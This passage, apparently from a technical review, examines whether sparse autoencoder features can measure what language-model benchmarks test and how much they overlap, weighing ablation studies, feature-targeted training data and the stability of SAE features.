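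The conversation-boundary feature probably ranks highly because every question starts a new conversation. Similarly, in Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the start of a document is among the best covered. Some features also activate more strongly than others wherever they occur, which raises their coverage scores in every benchmark. Dividing each feature's activation by its average on ordinary text would correct for this. Without that correction, a high coverage score doesn't show that the benchmark tests the feature heavily.

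### Coverage and what the questions require

Bohacek and colleagues also compared their method with Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a language model judges whether each question requires qualities such as problem-solving or creativity. They had another language model find the SAE features that match each quality, then averaged those features' coverage scores. In the published figures, the qualities that more questions require often have lower coverage scores, whereas they should generally have higher ones if coverage showed what a benchmark tests.

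| Benchmark | Quality | Questions that require it, according to the judge | Average coverage score of matching features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Problem-solving | 99% | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | Creativity | 0% | 0.06 |
| BBQ | Problem-solving | 78% | 0.02 |
| BBQ | Creativity | 1% | 0.22 |
| Vectara | Problem-solving | 99% | 0.38 |
| Vectara | Creativity | 1% | 0.98 |

In all three benchmarks, and in Social IQA, the quality that the fewest questions require has the highest average coverage of the seven. Errors by the judge may partly explain this, as it rated 99 per cent of summarising tasks as requiring problem-solving, which is strange. The labels may also be poorly matched to the qualities. But a simpler explanation is that features labelled as creative activate on text that resembles a story, such as a word problem about a girl and her socks, whether or not the question requires creativity.

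A feature can be missing from a benchmark suite even when the suite covers the subject named in the feature's label. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, the features missing from the whole suite include one labelled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry". But the suite contains MATH, and when the researchers used another method, EvalTree, to group MATH's questions by skill, one group was about geometric and trigonometric principles. The label may be wrong, or other features may represent trigonometry in these questions.

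The researchers also look for gaps in single benchmarks by giving a language model the list of missing features and asking which are absolutely critical to the benchmark. For LogicBench, a set of logical reasoning problems, the model's choices include a feature for mathematical and logical concepts in several languages. A multilingual test would need that feature, but a logic test in English doesn't. Asking for critical omissions also makes the model likely to find some.

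Bohacek and colleagues also compare the coverage of pairs of benchmarks, using the Jaccard index on Llama's features, and they call substantial overlap within a suite undesirable. Some of that overlap is hard to avoid when a method uses every token. If two unrelated benchmarks each activated a random 60 per cent of the dictionary, they would share 36 per cent of it and together cover 84 per cent, giving a Jaccard index of 0.43. The Qwen Team checked its overlaps against model scores, but Bohacek and colleagues don't, so it's unclear whether their pairs with high overlap are redundant.

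### Gaps that the questions confirm

More convincing examples come from benchmarks outside the main suite. For these, the researchers used Qwen3-4B with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of one part of a model from that part's input. Only some of the features have labels, and these are short.

SWE-Bench asks models to fix problems in real software projects. Features for web development, data plots and code testing have high coverage, which fits its list of 12 projects, including Django, Matplotlib and pytest. Features for compilation and computer security are among the least covered, and none of the projects is a compiler or a security tool. This gap limits the benchmark's content validity, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can fix a compiler. A developer could also learn this from the list of projects, but many benchmarks don't come with one.

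For MMLU, the researchers looked for pairs of features with very low coverage. One pair combined historical events with the Middle East, which suggested the Arab Spring, and another combined Cuba with invasions, which suggested the Cuban Missile Crisis. They report that a keyword search and a manual review found no questions on either topic. The review makes these gaps much more credible than the feature labels alone would. But a person had to guess which events the pairs stood for, and two confirmed gaps among more than 12 billion possible pairs (calculated from the feature numbers) don't show how often such guesses are right.

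Two of the features that MMLU covers least show why the review was necessary. They are labelled "History articles" and "Medical studies and patients", although MMLU includes both subjects. These features may represent a style of writing that exam questions don't use, such as that of an encyclopaedia article or a research abstract.

The researchers also ran Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and two sets of very hard questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They report how coverage and performance vary across features for these three benchmarks but don't name individual gaps, so readers can learn little from the results about which topics the benchmarks leave out.

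### Which features are relevant to a benchmark

Most features in a dictionary have little to do with any one benchmark. To estimate how many are relevant, Bohacek and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the labels of 45,199 Llama features and descriptions of 12 benchmarks, and had it classify whether activating each feature would plausibly help or hurt accuracy on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Relevant features, Llama 3.1 8B | Relevant features, Gemma 2 2B |
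|---|---|---|
| Vectara | 34.5% | 44.3% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 53.1% |
| SWE-Bench | 29.4% | 32.0% |
| MATH | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| GSM8K | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| WinoGrande | 4.9% | 8.2% |

If these judgements are even roughly right, an unfiltered overlap figure may mostly reflect irrelevant features. Suppose GSM8K activates 27,000 Llama features, of which 4,000 are relevant, and another benchmark activates 30 per cent of the relevant features and 80 per cent of the rest. The containment of GSM8K in that benchmark would be 73 per cent, even though the benchmark would lack most of the relevant features.

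The Qwen Team did not filter out irrelevant features when calculating overlap. It used the features active at the last token of each question, where a larger share may be relevant, but nobody has measured this. The 63 per cent containment of GSM8K in MATH could therefore be higher or lower if only relevant features were counted.

The judge's only information about a feature is its label, which may be inaccurate, and Bohacek and colleagues don't report how well the relevance judgements agree with those of human experts. The benchmarks rank in a similar order for both models (the rank correlation across all 12 is 0.96, calculated from their figures), which they take as a sign that relevance depends on the benchmark and not on the SAE. But both rankings came from the same judge and the same benchmark descriptions, and a broad description should make more features seem relevant in any dictionary.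 The percentages also don't show how many features a benchmark activates, since the judge had no activation data.

For their main results, the researchers keep the full dictionary because a filter could introduce bias. They accept that some poor and nearly duplicate features remain, and recommend filtering only when a person inspects the results. Avoiding this bias is useful in a search for unexpected gaps, since a judge might well dismiss a relevant feature. For example, a feature for foreign names may seem irrelevant to logic, yet naming the characters Omar and Mahmoud reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy in one of the researchers' experiments.

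The argument is weaker for measuring overlap, because the full dictionary isn't neutral either. It gives the most weight to whatever the SAE happened to split into the most features, which depends partly on its training data. If a dictionary has 200 features for polite conversation and five for fractions, conversation gets 40 times the weight. Reporting overlap both with and without a filter would be better. The researchers have published their relevance judgements, so this would take little work for the benchmarks they cover.

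Jiang and colleagues show how much the choice of features can change a comparison. When they grouped 1,000 GSM8K solutions using ordinary text embeddings, the groups differed in content, such as money, time or counting objects. When they used only the 500 SAE features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups differed in how the solutions were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". A developer could also compare two benchmarks on reasoning features alone, but she would have to choose those features before seeing the overlap. Otherwise, she could pick whichever set gave the answer she wanted.

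Model scores offer another way to judge which features matter. Competency Gaps gives each feature a performance score, the model's average score on a benchmark's questions, weighted by how active the feature is on each one. In the three-feature example, if the model answers only question 1 correctly, feature 1 gets 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 and feature 2 gets 1. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low performance score may mean only that the feature is active on hard questions. A low score is a reason to investigate a feature but doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.

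### Subtracting feature frequencies

Jiang and colleagues' method, dataset diffing, compares two collections of text. They pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from Goodfire, and record which features are active anywhere in it. For each feature, they calculate the share of texts in each collection that activate it, then subtract one share from the other. The features with the largest differences show how the collections differ. The Qwen Team used a similar subtraction to find features that mark toxic text.

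In an invented example, a feature for prices is active on 40 per cent of GSM8K questions and 5 per cent of MATH questions, while a feature for fractions is active on 30 per cent of GSM8K questions and 35 per cent of MATH questions. Comparing footprints would count both features as fully shared. Subtracting the MATH rate from the GSM8K rate gives 35 percentage points for prices and −5 for fractions, so the price feature distinguishes the benchmarks much better.

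These frequencies don't systematically rise with the number of questions, as the size of a footprint does, but they still depend on the questions' length. Chance can also produce differences, because the method compares tens of thousands of features. Jiang and colleagues keep differences above three percentage points. With 1,000 questions from each of two identical sources, a feature active on 10 per cent of them would show a difference that large in a given direction about 1.3 per cent of the time, so about 60 of 5,000 such features would pass by chance. A split-half comparison would show how large a difference chance can produce.

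The researchers tested the method on collections with known differences, using film descriptions of different genres and chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for no relation. As a baseline, they asked GPT-5 to describe the main difference in a sentence.

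| Known difference | SAE features | Language-model baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Film genre | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Tone of chatbot answers | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The SAE was therefore clearly worse on genre and about equal on tone. The scoring rules may also have helped it, because the judge had to use the closest match when a description listed several items, and the SAE offered five features against a single sentence. But the judge may sometimes have been too strict. For the "organized" tone, it gave only 0.5 to the top feature, which was about transitions between questions and answers. The instructions for that tone asked for answers formatted as a list of frequently asked questions, so the feature described the texts quite accurately.

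Cost is a clearer advantage. For more complex comparisons, the researchers had a language model relabel the top 200 features and summarise them as up to ten proposed differences. They compared this with two methods that used language models to find differences and then either summarised or clustered them.

| Comparison | Tokens, SAE method | Tokens, language-model methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 to 27.5 million |
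| One model against another | 0.7 million | 1.3 to 1.7 million |
| Answers with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 13.3 to 15.4 million |

The SAE saves the most tokens when the same texts appear in many comparisons, because it has to process each text only once. A language model judged the SAE's proposed differences to be real more often than the baselines' when the comparison involved many models, and about as often when it involved two. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the method on pairs of benchmarks, and their language-model methods compare answers to the same prompt, which two benchmarks wouldn't provide. If the results carry over, a developer comparing GSM8K with MATH would save about half the tokens and get results of similar quality, and someone maintaining a large collection of benchmarks could save much more.

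### Gaps that the method cannot find

Neither method can detect a gap in concepts that the features don't represent. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that Competency Gaps, by construction, cannot detect a concept the model lacks. If two benchmarks differ only in such a concept, their footprints will look the same. This is most worrying for tests like Humanity's Last Exam, because a model as small as Qwen3-4B may lack some of the specialist concepts the questions require.

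The SAE can also lack a feature for something the model represents. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Using an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, they found the planted patterns. With a Gemma 2 2B SAE of about 16,000 features, they found none. That SAE often had no relevant feature; for example, none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". With a Gemma SAE of about 65,000 features, they found some of the patterns, along with much more noise.

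A comparison using the smaller Gemma SAE would not reveal that a suite has no Croatian questions. A developer who needs her model to work in Croatian would have to find that gap by reading the questions. She could also write a few Croatian questions and check whether any feature distinguishes them from the same questions in English. If none does, she can't use the SAE to determine whether a benchmark covers Croatian.

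## Experiments that change the model or the data

A feature can be active on two benchmarks without helping the model answer either, so a record of active features can't show which ones matter. Removing the model's feature for coloured household objects probably wouldn't stop it from solving the problems about Candy's thread and Gina's socks, but removing its feature for turning ratios into percentages might make it fail both.

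An experiment changes something and measures the effect on scores. Ablation means removing part of a model, such as a feature or a set of weights (the numbers the model learned in training). It needs a comparison, because damage to almost any part of a model can lower its scores. A five-point fall after removing 100 features means little unless removing 100 other features of similar activity has a smaller effect. Researchers can also change the questions or the training data instead of the model's internals.

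*Qwen-Scope* includes a case study of a model that mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers found a highly active feature for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then answered in English only. One case doesn't show how often this works, but it suggests that an SAE feature can affect what a model writes.

### Removing the weights behind ten abilities

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used ablation to find which abilities ten benchmarks depend on. They removed weights rather than SAE features, so their results are evidence about what the benchmarks require but don't directly test feature overlap.

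The researchers adapted their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense and causal, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The other three are long-term knowledge (facts learned in training), contextual recall (details from a passage) and semantic relationships (how the people or things in a passage are related).

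1. Have a language model, o4-mini, write 2,000 multiple-choice questions that require the ability.
2. Train a copy of the tested model on these questions to find how sensitive its error is to each weight, then discard the copy.
3. Give each weight θ an importance of |∂L/∂θ · θ|, where *L* is the error on the questions. This estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero.
4. In the original model, set the most important 1.024 per cent of the MLP weights to zero. The MLPs are the parts of each layer that process each token's vector separately.
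5. Run the original and ablated models on each benchmark.

The Ability Impact Score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that the ablation removes. With *P* for accuracy, it is:

$$\mathrm{AIS} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

To check the questions, the researchers had ten volunteers match a sample of them to the ten abilities. The volunteers chose the intended ability 92.2 per cent of the time. The researchers ablated only MLP weights because removing attention weights as well reduced GSM8K accuracy from 77 to about 10 per cent and made the model's answers incoherent.

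For Llama 3.1 8B, the highest score often belongs to an ability that the benchmark's name doesn't suggest.

| Benchmark | Ability the name suggests | Its score | Highest-scoring ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Commonsense and temporal reasoning, both 0.033 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
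| Natural Questions | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 |

The result for CommonsenseQA is particularly odd, since commonsense reasoning has the joint lowest score of the ten abilities. The benchmark may depend more on finding patterns than on common sense, or the ablation may have missed the weights that matter for common sense.

Many of the differences are small. GSM8K accuracy was 73.5 per cent after ablating contextual recall and 74.2 per cent after ablating quantitative reasoning, a difference of nine questions out of 1,319. Kim and colleagues report that removing some abilities improved LogiQA accuracy by one to two percentage points, but their published scores show a gain of at most 0.7 points.

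General damage to the model may explain part of the results. Kim and colleagues report no comparison with removing the same number of random weights, or weights that matter for text of any kind. On MBPP, the ten scores all lie between 0.092 and 0.132. The researchers conclude that programming requires almost every ability, but one would also expect such similar scores if each ablation did general damage that made the model a little worse at writing code.

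The published scores don't match the formula either. Ablating contextual recall reduced accuracy on Natural Questions from 17.9 to 12.0 per cent, for which the formula gives a score of 0.33, but the published score is 0.088. For GSM8K, the formula gives 0.049 and the published score is 0.072. It is therefore unsafe to compare the size of scores across benchmarks. The order of abilities within a benchmark may be more reliable, since contextual recall scores above quantitative reasoning on both benchmarks with either the published scores or the formula's.

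That order offers another way to compare benchmarks. If two benchmarks depend on the same abilities, their ten scores should fall in a similar order. The rank correlations below come from the published scores.

| Pair | Rank correlation across ten abilities |
|---|---|
| HumanEval and MBPP (both coding) | 0.57 |
| HumanEval and GSM8K | −0.01 |
| CommonsenseQA and Natural Questions (both question answering) | −0.22 |

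The coding pair is consistent with the cluster the Qwen Team found among code benchmarks, but ten abilities are too few to rule out chance. The last pair supports the researchers' point that benchmarks with similar descriptions can require different things.

These profiles may not hold for other models. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and measured how similar the three models' profiles were for each benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.64, which they take as broad agreement because it exceeds 0.5. But by the formula they give, Llama's profiles for CommonsenseQA and Natural Questions, which they present as sharply different, have a higher similarity of 0.75. Some software takes a square root in this calculation. If theirs did, the comparable figure would be 0.50, so the models may agree better than this comparison suggests.

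### Changing the questions

Bohacek and colleagues changed the wording of a question to test one of the gaps their method had found. A feature labelled "Foreign languages, names" had a low performance score in Qwen3-4B. They wrote one logic problem about two people and ran it ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with them named Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly eight times without the names and three times with them.

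The evidence is weak, although the researchers call it direct evidence of a real weakness. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test), and all 20 runs used the same problem. The experiment also didn't test names such as Tom and Jack, so adding any names might have made the problem harder. The researchers didn't change the feature itself. A stronger test would suppress it while the model reads about Omar and Mahmoud, and check whether the model's accuracy recovers.

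In another test, the researchers identified the 100 features with the highest performance scores in Llama 3.1 8B and removed the 100 benchmark questions most strongly associated with them. The median performance score across features fell by 0.6 per cent. Doing the same for the 100 lowest-scoring features raised the median by 1.3 per cent. The researchers take these changes as a sign that the method finds meaningful information about concepts.

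However, the direction of both changes follows almost entirely from how the score works. A feature can score highly only if the model correctly answered most of the questions that activate it strongly, so removing those questions removes mostly correct answers. The same would happen if the features were meaningless and their activity random.

Removing questions solely according to whether the model answered them correctly also changes accuracy by about the right amount. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of 10,000 questions correctly. Removing 100 correct answers lowers its accuracy to 59.6 per cent, or by 0.7 per cent in relative terms. Removing 100 wrong answers raises it to 60.6 per cent, or by 1.0 per cent. The actual suite has more than 10,000 questions, since Bohacek and colleagues removed less than 1 per cent of the data, so the expected changes may be somewhat smaller. Removing 100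 correctly answered questions at random from the same benchmarks would show how much of the effect, if any, depends on the features.

### Adding missing features to training data

If features matter for ability, training a model on examples that activate missing features should improve it more than training on other examples. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

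The method starts with a small training set and a large collection of text relevant to the task. A language model uses the features' descriptions to classify which are relevant to the task. A relevant feature is missing if the large collection activates it but the training set doesn't. Feature coverage is the number of relevant features that the training set activates, divided by the number that the large collection activates. Feature coverage is close to the containment of the collection's footprint in the training set's footprint, counting only relevant features.

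For each missing feature, they generate new examples in three steps.

1. A language model writes a few examples from the feature's description.
2. The SAE identifies one example that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
3. The language model sees this pair and writes more examples, and the researchers keep those that activate the feature strongly enough.

The method did better than seven other ways of generating training data. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on three of the four tasks. The toxicity measure reflects how well the model ranks toxic text above clean text. The last row gives the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length.

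| Task | Baseline | Best of the seven other methods | Feature coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Judging which answer is better, accuracy | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions, win rate | 1.8% | 11.3% | 20.3% |

The size of the advantage depends on the setup. In a separate test of toxicity detection, the same model reached only 49.1, lower than six of the seven other methods in the main comparison. A difference in the number of generated examples may explain this, since Li and colleagues found that more examples per feature improved the result.

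A more controlled experiment on toxicity detection always used 200 training examples, but varied whether they covered 30, 60, 90 or 100 per cent of the missing features. Performance rose at each step, so the improvement can't have come from more data. It could still have come from more varied examples, whatever features they activated. Variety alone is a less likely explanation, though, because Li and colleagues report that general measures of variety in words, grammar and meaning were only weakly related to performance, while feature coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with it. Training on 200 equally varied examples that activate only features already covered would test this more directly.

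This is the best evidence here that covering a feature matters for performance. But many of the toxicity features represent topics, such as robbery or cheating in tests, and it's unsurprising that examples about robbery help a model recognise harmful requests about robbery. The result doesn't show that two mathematics benchmarks with the same features require the same reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that features from a single layer may be insufficient for complex reasoning, citing their preliminary results on GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

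They also selected relevant features before measuring coverage, so their results support a filtered measure of overlap more than the unfiltered one the Qwen Team used for benchmarks.

One of their findings supports using a single model to compare benchmarks for other models. Data they generated from Llama's features raised toxicity detection scores from 27.7 to 47.2 in Mistral 7B and from 51.4 to 68.2 in Qwen2 7B. Qwen2 improved more with data based on Llama's features than with data based on its own. Missing features identified with one model can therefore point to gaps in the data that matter for another.

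*Qwen-Scope* uses a similar method for safety training. Its generated examples activated 99.74 per cent of the target features, partly because the method kept only examples that activated their target. The effect on the model's behaviour is more informative. The Qwen Team reports that the model performed nearly as well after training on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated safety examples as after training on 120,000 real ones. However, the amount of real data is an unreliable basis for comparison, because accuracy did not rise steadily with it. Accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was 71.75 per cent with 8,000 real examples, 70.25 with 40,000 and 78.75 with 120,000.

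### Toxicity features across languages

The Qwen Team's toxicity study allows a comparison between the overlap of features and their practical use. The team varied the language of the text but not the model. It used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B with text in 13 languages, including English, Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Amharic, and compared the languages by their top ten toxicity features.

It then used the English features to classify text in the other languages. A text counted as toxic if any of the selected features was active on any token. This rule needs no further training, and on English text its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was above 0.90 in both models.

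Overlap and transfer followed a similar pattern. European languages tended to share more of their top features, and English features worked well on Russian and French. More distant languages shared fewer, and English features worked less well on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. In this case, shared features do seem to go with practical usefulness. The team describes the two patterns separately and doesn't report a correlation between them, though it could calculate one from the 12 pairs that include English.

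The F1 scores need to be compared with a baseline of 0.67. Half of the test texts are toxic, so a rule that calls everything toxic would get that score. The team also picks the best layer for each language using the test data, which makes transfer look slightly better than it would be in practice.

The number of shared features could still predict transfer poorly. The English classifier works nearly as well with very few features as with ten. If two languages share only their strongest feature, the Jaccard index of their top-ten lists is 1/19, or about 0.05, yet that feature may be enough to classify text in both. Two languages could also share nine weak features but differ in the one that contributes most to classification. A count of features shared by GSM8K and MATH has the same weakness, because it gives every feature equal weight.

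Transfer of this kind shows that a feature can detect toxic text in a second language, but not that the model uses the feature when deciding how to respond. Likewise, a feature could reliably identify percentage problems in two benchmarks without helping the model solve them.

### Removing the features that two benchmarks share

A direct test would remove the features shared by two benchmarks, such as GSM8K and MATH, and measure how far both scores fall.

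1. Split each benchmark's questions in half, using one half to find features and the other to measure scores.
2. Find the features that both benchmarks activate, reading every token of the questions and the model's answers.
3. For each benchmark, choose an equal number of features that only this benchmark activates, with similar frequency and strength.
4. Remove the shared features while the model answers, and record its scores. Do the same with each unshared set.
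5. Repeat the ablations on an unrelated benchmark, such as a history quiz.

To remove a set of features *S* from an activation vector *x*, the researcher subtracts each feature's direction $d_j$ multiplied by its score $z_j$:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j\,d_j$$

This leaves everything else in the vector unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Each benchmark needs its own set of unshared features for comparison. A feature that only GSM8K activates is inactive on MATH, so removing it should barely affect MATH scores. If the researcher compared the shared features only with GSM8K's unshared ones, the shared features would look more important to MATH regardless of what they represented. Matching shared and unshared features by frequency may also be difficult because the most common features are likely to be shared, and some of them may have to be left out of the test.

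| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Shared features matter more than unshared ones for GSM8K and MATH, but little for history | The benchmarks depend on something in common, as the micro-capability assumption predicts |
| Shared features matter more for all three | The overlap mostly reflects general processing, such as reading a question or formatting an answer |
| Shared features matter more for only one of GSM8K and MATH | One benchmark requires something that the other only mentions |
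| Shared features matter no more than unshared ones | Overlap says little about common abilities, or the model can compensate for the lost features |

The last result would be the hardest to interpret. If several features carry similar information, removing one may have little effect even when the model normally uses it. The researcher could check this by removing larger sets of features to see whether a difference appears. Small effects would also be hard to detect. Half of GSM8K is about 660 questions, and if two ablated versions of a model disagree on 10 per cent of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points.

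None of the experiments described above removes the features that two benchmarks share. Kim and colleagues come closest. Their method could be adapted to pairs of benchmarks by using GSM8K questions, instead of questions about an ability, to find the important weights, then removing those weights and measuring how far MATH scores fall. Testing whether overlap is informative would require running either this experiment or one that removes shared features on many pairs. If feature overlap measures shared abilities, removing what a model needs for one benchmark should lower its scores on a second benchmark more when the two overlap more.

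## Whether the features are stable enough to count

Every overlap figure comes from a particular SAE, and a second SAE trained on the same model would learn a partly different set of features. A developer who reads that MATH covers 63 per cent of GSM8K's features needs to know whether a second SAE would give roughly the same figure. Researchers have measured how features change with the random initialisation, the length of training and the size of the dictionary. Working out what those results mean for overlap takes a further step.

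### Two SAEs trained on the same data

An SAE's weights start as random numbers generated from a value called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed.

The numbering of features is arbitrary, so the researchers had to find out which feature in one SAE corresponds to which in the other.

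1. Calculate the cosine similarity between each feature's direction in one SAE and each direction in the other.
2. Give every feature exactly one partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest average similarity.
3. Do this once with the decoder's directions and once with the encoder's.
4. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

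A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. The similarities fall into two groups, one high and one low, so most features have either a clear match or no close match.

A blog post by EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose work, reports that two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 53 per cent of their roughly 32,000 features. The paper gives 42 per cent for what looks like the same setup. The reason for the difference is unclear, so it's safest to read both as "about half". For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent. The Qwen Team's largest dictionaries are about that size, although they were trained on the residual stream and the Llama SAEs on the output of an MLP.

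Larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the shared percentage, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than Top-k SAEs, the kind the Qwen Team released.

Features found in only one SAE can still be meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description predicted well where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. By contrast, a feature for percentage symbols appeared in both. Relying on one SAE to list the features a benchmark leaves out is therefore risky, since a second SAE might not have those features at all. Even among nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

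The most frequently active features were the most likely to recur, and the rarest were the least likely, with many exceptions. This is a problem for footprints, which count every feature once and can therefore consist mostly of rare features. Weighting features by how often they are active would give more influence to the ones that recur.

An invented example shows how much a new seed could change an overlap figure. GSM8K's footprint has 4,000 features, of which 42 per cent recur in a second SAE trained with a different seed. MATH contains 85 per cent of the recurring features and 47 per cent of the others, so the overall containment is 63 per cent. In the second SAE, different features replace the 2,320 that didn't recur. If MATH contains 37 per cent of the replacements, the containment falls to 57 per cent.

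Features don't vary independently. If the second SAE happens to divide everyday objects more finely, hundreds of features could change together. If the replacements did vary independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 0.6 percentage points, because there are so many of them. We can't tell from the 30 and 42 per cent figures which case is closer to the truth.

### Consistency scores and the length of training

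Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can achieve much better consistency, and report a score of 0.80 for Top-k SAEs on language-model activations. That score is the average cosine similarity of the matched features, so it can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, which is the share of features above a cutoff.

With an average similarity of 0.80, anywhere from 33 to 100 per cent of the features could pass the 0.7 cutoff. All of them would pass if each had a similarity of exactly 0.80, but only a third would pass if that third matched perfectly and the rest fell just below 0.7.

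Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of a few features from a fixed dictionary, and no two sparse codes produce the same vector. With enough varied data, any two SAEs that reconstruct those vectors perfectly, using the right number of active features, must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features. In a simulation with 16 true features in eight dimensions, Top-k SAEs scored 0.97 against the true dictionary, and standard SAEs scored 0.63.

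Real models seem to behave differently from the simulation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) counted a feature in one SAE as shared if its decoder similarity to some feature in the other was at least 0.7. On GPT-2, Top-k SAEs shared 47 per cent of their features across seeds, and SAEs with an L1 penalty shared 78 per cent. The L1 SAEs also shared more in the other seven models compared. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and nobody knows how many true features a model has, or whether true features are the right way to describe it. The simulation therefore only weakly supports counting features in the Qwen Team's SAEs.

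Where these match rates are low, part of the reason may be that the SAEs needed more training. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, compared SAEs for Pythia-70M at successive points in training. The share of features with a close match in an SAE trained from another seed rose as training went on, reaching 20 per cent after 200 million activations. That figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's results, because Li used a stricter cutoff of 0.9 and Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens.

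Two of Li's SAEs had the same starting weights but saw the data in a different order. Their match rate fell to 30 per cent during training, which was still higher than the rate between SAEs with different seeds. SAEs with the same starting weights can therefore look more consistent than independent ones. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them could overstate how stable the features are.

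Even closely matched features aren't always active together. When a feature with a match above 0.9 was active on a token, its partner in the other SAE was active on the same token 84 per cent of the time. If the same rate held at the last token of a question, a feature active on only one question in a benchmark would have about a one in six chance of dropping out of the footprint. The Top-k cutoff may cause some of these mismatches, since a feature that ranks 50th in one SAE may rank 51st in another. A researcher could recount the footprints with a slightly looser cutoff to check whether the overlap changes.

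### How larger dictionaries split features

A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, separate features were active on base64's letters, digits and encoded text.

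Leask and colleagues asked whether any SAE gives a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be divided further. They added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Many of these features improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed some information altogether. In one GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size.

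They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, to see whether the features were made of simpler parts. A feature for Einstein split into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Larger dictionaries were therefore more complete, but their features were often combinations of simpler ones.

SAEs learn features for combinations of concepts because they have to use few features at a time. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features, one for each colour and shape, uses two to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. In a Top-k SAE, this would free a place for another feature.

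How a dictionary splits features can change an overlap figure completely. In the invented example below, benchmark A asks for percentages of household objects and benchmark B asks for percentages in equations. The small dictionary has a single percentage feature. One larger dictionary splits it by context, and another splits it by how the percentage is written.

| Dictionary | Active on A | Active on B | Containment of A in B |
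|---|---|---|---|
| Small | percentage; household objects | percentage; equations | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Larger, split by context | percentage of objects; household objects | percentage in equations; equations | 0/2 = 0 |
| Larger, split by wording | "%"; "per cent"; "percentage"; household objects | "%"; "per cent"; "percentage"; equations | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The questions and the model are the same in every row. Splitting a feature lowers the overlap when the benchmarks activate different parts of it, and raises the overlap when both activate all the parts. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily give a more accurate figure.

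The small dictionary may be right here, because both benchmarks test percentages. But if the model handles percentages of objects quite differently from percentages in an equation, the low overlap is informative. The dictionary alone can't show whether the model does this, since an SAE may split a feature only because splitting uses its limited places efficiently.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. For benchmark overlap, this involves a trade-off, because smaller dictionaries are more stable across seeds but can miss concepts. Jiang and colleagues found that a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 features had none for Croatian. A researcher who reports that one benchmark covers 63 per cent of another should at least give the dictionary size and avoid comparing that figure with one from an SAE of a different size.

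### Massive activations

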